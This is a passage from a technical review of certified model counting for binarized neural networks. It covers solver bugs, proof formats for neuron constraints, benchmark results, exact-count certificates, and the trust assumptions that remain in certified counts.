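- CryptoMiniSat, the SAT solver inside ApproxMC, had a bug in its handling of XOR constraints. The solver kept each constraint both in compact form and as clauses, and a shortcut meant to save time had made this arrangement so complicated that the developers' random tests could not find the bug.
- ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, although the guarantee assumes fair coin flips.
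- Certain random seeds could send the program into an infinite loop.
- The written proof of the guarantee omitted the condition ε ≤ 1, as mentioned earlier.

The missing condition has a limited effect. For larger tolerances (ε), it raises the proved bound on the probability of one of the four failure events from 1/62.5 to 1/10.84, and the bound for a whole round from 0.36 to about 0.44. This is still below one half, so taking the median would work but need more rounds. NPAQ's published counts all used ε of 0.8 or less. Tan and colleagues fixed the three faults in the software, but nobody appears to have checked whether the solver bug changed any published count.

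### Proof steps for neurons

Yang and colleagues extended the proof format in 2025 so that a single step can derive a clause from a neuron constraint. Their example has the neuron x4 ⇔ x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 2, the clauses "x1 or ¬x2", "¬x1 or x3" and "¬x4", and an XOR constraint requiring an odd number of x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 to be true. The proof that this formula has no solutions goes as follows:

1. The neuron's output x4 is 0, so x1 and x3 can't both be 1. This gives the clause "¬x1 or ¬x3".
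2. For the same reason, ¬x2 and x3 can't both be true, which gives "x2 or ¬x3".
3. If x3 were 1, x1 would have to be 0 and x2 would have to be 1, which violates "x1 or ¬x2". So x3 is 0.
4. The clause "¬x1 or x3" now makes x1 equal to 0, and "x1 or ¬x2" makes x2 equal to 0.
5. Exactly two of x1, ¬x2 and ¬x3 are then true, which violates the XOR constraint.

To check the first step, the checker assumes the opposite of the new clause, that x1 and x3 are both 1. These two true literals reach the threshold, which forces x4 to be 1. The formula requires x4 to be 0, so the assumption is impossible and the clause is valid.

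The solver records a neuron step only if the step contributed to a conflict, which keeps the proofs short. Yang and colleagues had to at least partly disable two of the solver's techniques because the proof format couldn't express the reasoning behind them. The new checker for these proofs is formally verified, down to its machine code. Adapting CertCheck only required defining neuron constraints in Isabelle/HOL and applying the existing theorems.

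### Certified counts for binarized networks

Yang and colleagues tested the result on the 960 robustness queries from the NPAQ study, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. They limited counting and checking to 5,000 seconds each.

| Form of the network | Counted, with a certificate | Counted and checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clauses (CNF) | 663 | 41 |
| Neuron constraints | 832 | 827 |

On the queries that both methods certified, the new method was 218 times faster on average. There are at most 41 of these, probably among the easiest, so the speed-up on a typical query could be quite different. The difference in coverage is much stronger evidence than the speed-up. CertCheck verified 99% of the certificates for neuron constraints but only 6% of those for clauses. The published averages imply that counting and checking together took just under six minutes per successful query.

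Helper variables are the main reason the clause version fails. The counter can distinguish solutions by their input bits alone, but CertCheck needs a value for every variable to confirm that a solution satisfies every clause. At ε = 0.8, nine rounds can list up to about 1,300 solutions. For a formula with a million variables, those solutions contain 1.3 billion values, or roughly 10 gigabytes of text. Without splitting neurons into clauses, the largest network in the benchmark needs about 500 variables, so the same number of solutions takes about 650,000 values.

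A count of zero is the easiest to certify because it requires only one proof of unsatisfiability and involves no randomness. The benchmark has 125 queries with no misclassified inputs. With a limit of 500 seconds each for solving and checking, the new tools certified 124 of them, while a leading clause-based solver and its checker certified 77.

Yang and colleagues also found a bug in the new solver when they ran the benchmark through the certification tools. Ordinary testing had missed it. When a neuron's output is 0, fewer than k of its n literals are true, so at least n − k + 1 of the negated literals are true. The solver switches to this negated form, but it didn't update its record of which values to count. For the neuron v1 ⇔ x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 with v1 = 0, at least two inputs must be 0, but the solver could count an input of 1 towards those two. It then made false deductions, which could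 exclude real solutions and make the count too low.

Many of the benchmark's queries are small enough that a short program can confirm the count by testing every input. Trojan and fairness queries are far too large for this, so certificates are more valuable for them, but nobody appears to have published a certified count for either.

### Certificates for exact counts

An exact count can have a certificate that doesn't depend on chance. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) describes CPOG, a format that contains a circuit and a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the formula. The circuit is structured so that its solutions are easy to count. *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation* (Bryant, Tan and Heule, 2025) extends the method to formulas with helper variables. The circuit in this version also describes how to set the helper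 variables for each solution over the remaining variables.

Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn CPOG certificates into theorems in Lean, another proof assistant. They did this for 96 of 180 formulas from a model counting competition. Using 7.9 terabytes of certificates, they also proved that there are about 1.09 × 10^20 Latin squares of order 8 (grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column).

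These methods would remove δ from a BNN count, but they are limited by exact counting. The exact counter Ganak failed on more than half of the robustness queries, even though it did not have to produce certificates.

For small counts, a complete list of solutions may be a simpler certificate. McCreesh and colleagues built a formally verified checker for such lists. The proofs it checks can use the simplifications that lose solutions, as long as those simplifications never change a variable in the projection set. The checker works with linear inequalities, and two inequalities describe a neuron exactly, so it seems well suited to queries with a few hundred misclassified images. No published study has tested this approach on a BNN.

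### What a certified count still takes on trust

The random bits must be uniform, and nobody may choose them after seeing the formula. Someone who could choose them could search for bits that produce a wrong count with a valid certificate.

If an analyst runs a certified count ten times at δ = 0.2 and reports only the most convenient result, the guarantee allows up to an 89% chance that at least one of the ten falls outside the tolerance. Even estimates within the tolerance vary, so the lowest of ten would be biased downward. An analyst can prevent both problems by committing to a public source of random bits before the first run, such as a future lottery draw that seeds a generator.

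CertCheck starts from a formula, so it can't detect a mistake in the translation from the trained network. If an encoder failed to reverse the inequality for neurons with a negative α, every count could be wrong even though every certificate was valid. Keeping neurons whole instead of encoding them as clauses reduces this risk, because the input file then lists each neuron's literals and threshold directly, but the thresholds could still be wrong. Running the network on random inputs and comparing its outputs with the formula's would catch most systematic errors.

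Fichte and Szeider close this gap for mathematical objects by asking the user to prove an "encoding lemma", which states that the formula's solutions match the objects one for one. For Latin squares, the encoder and its lemmas took 983 lines of Lean. An equivalent lemma for BNNs would cover how weights and normalization constants are translated into neuron constraints, but nobody appears to have written a machine-checkable one.

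A person has to check how the property is stated. A certificate would not have shown that *BDD4BNN* and NPAQ defined adversarial inputs differently, or which direction of bias a fairness formula describes. The projection set needs the same check, because a count over the wrong variables is wrong even if it is certified.

Finally, the checking tools could have faults. Isabelle/HOL generates CertCheck's core as program code, which a compiler then combines with handwritten code for reading files and calling the outside proof checker. The proof covers neither the handwritten code nor the compiler. Among checkers for exact counts, Fichte and Szeider found that an unverified CPOG checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because of a one-line error in its handling of fractions. The verified checker for the same format got all 91 right, although its correctness proof had relied on two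 unproved lemmas.
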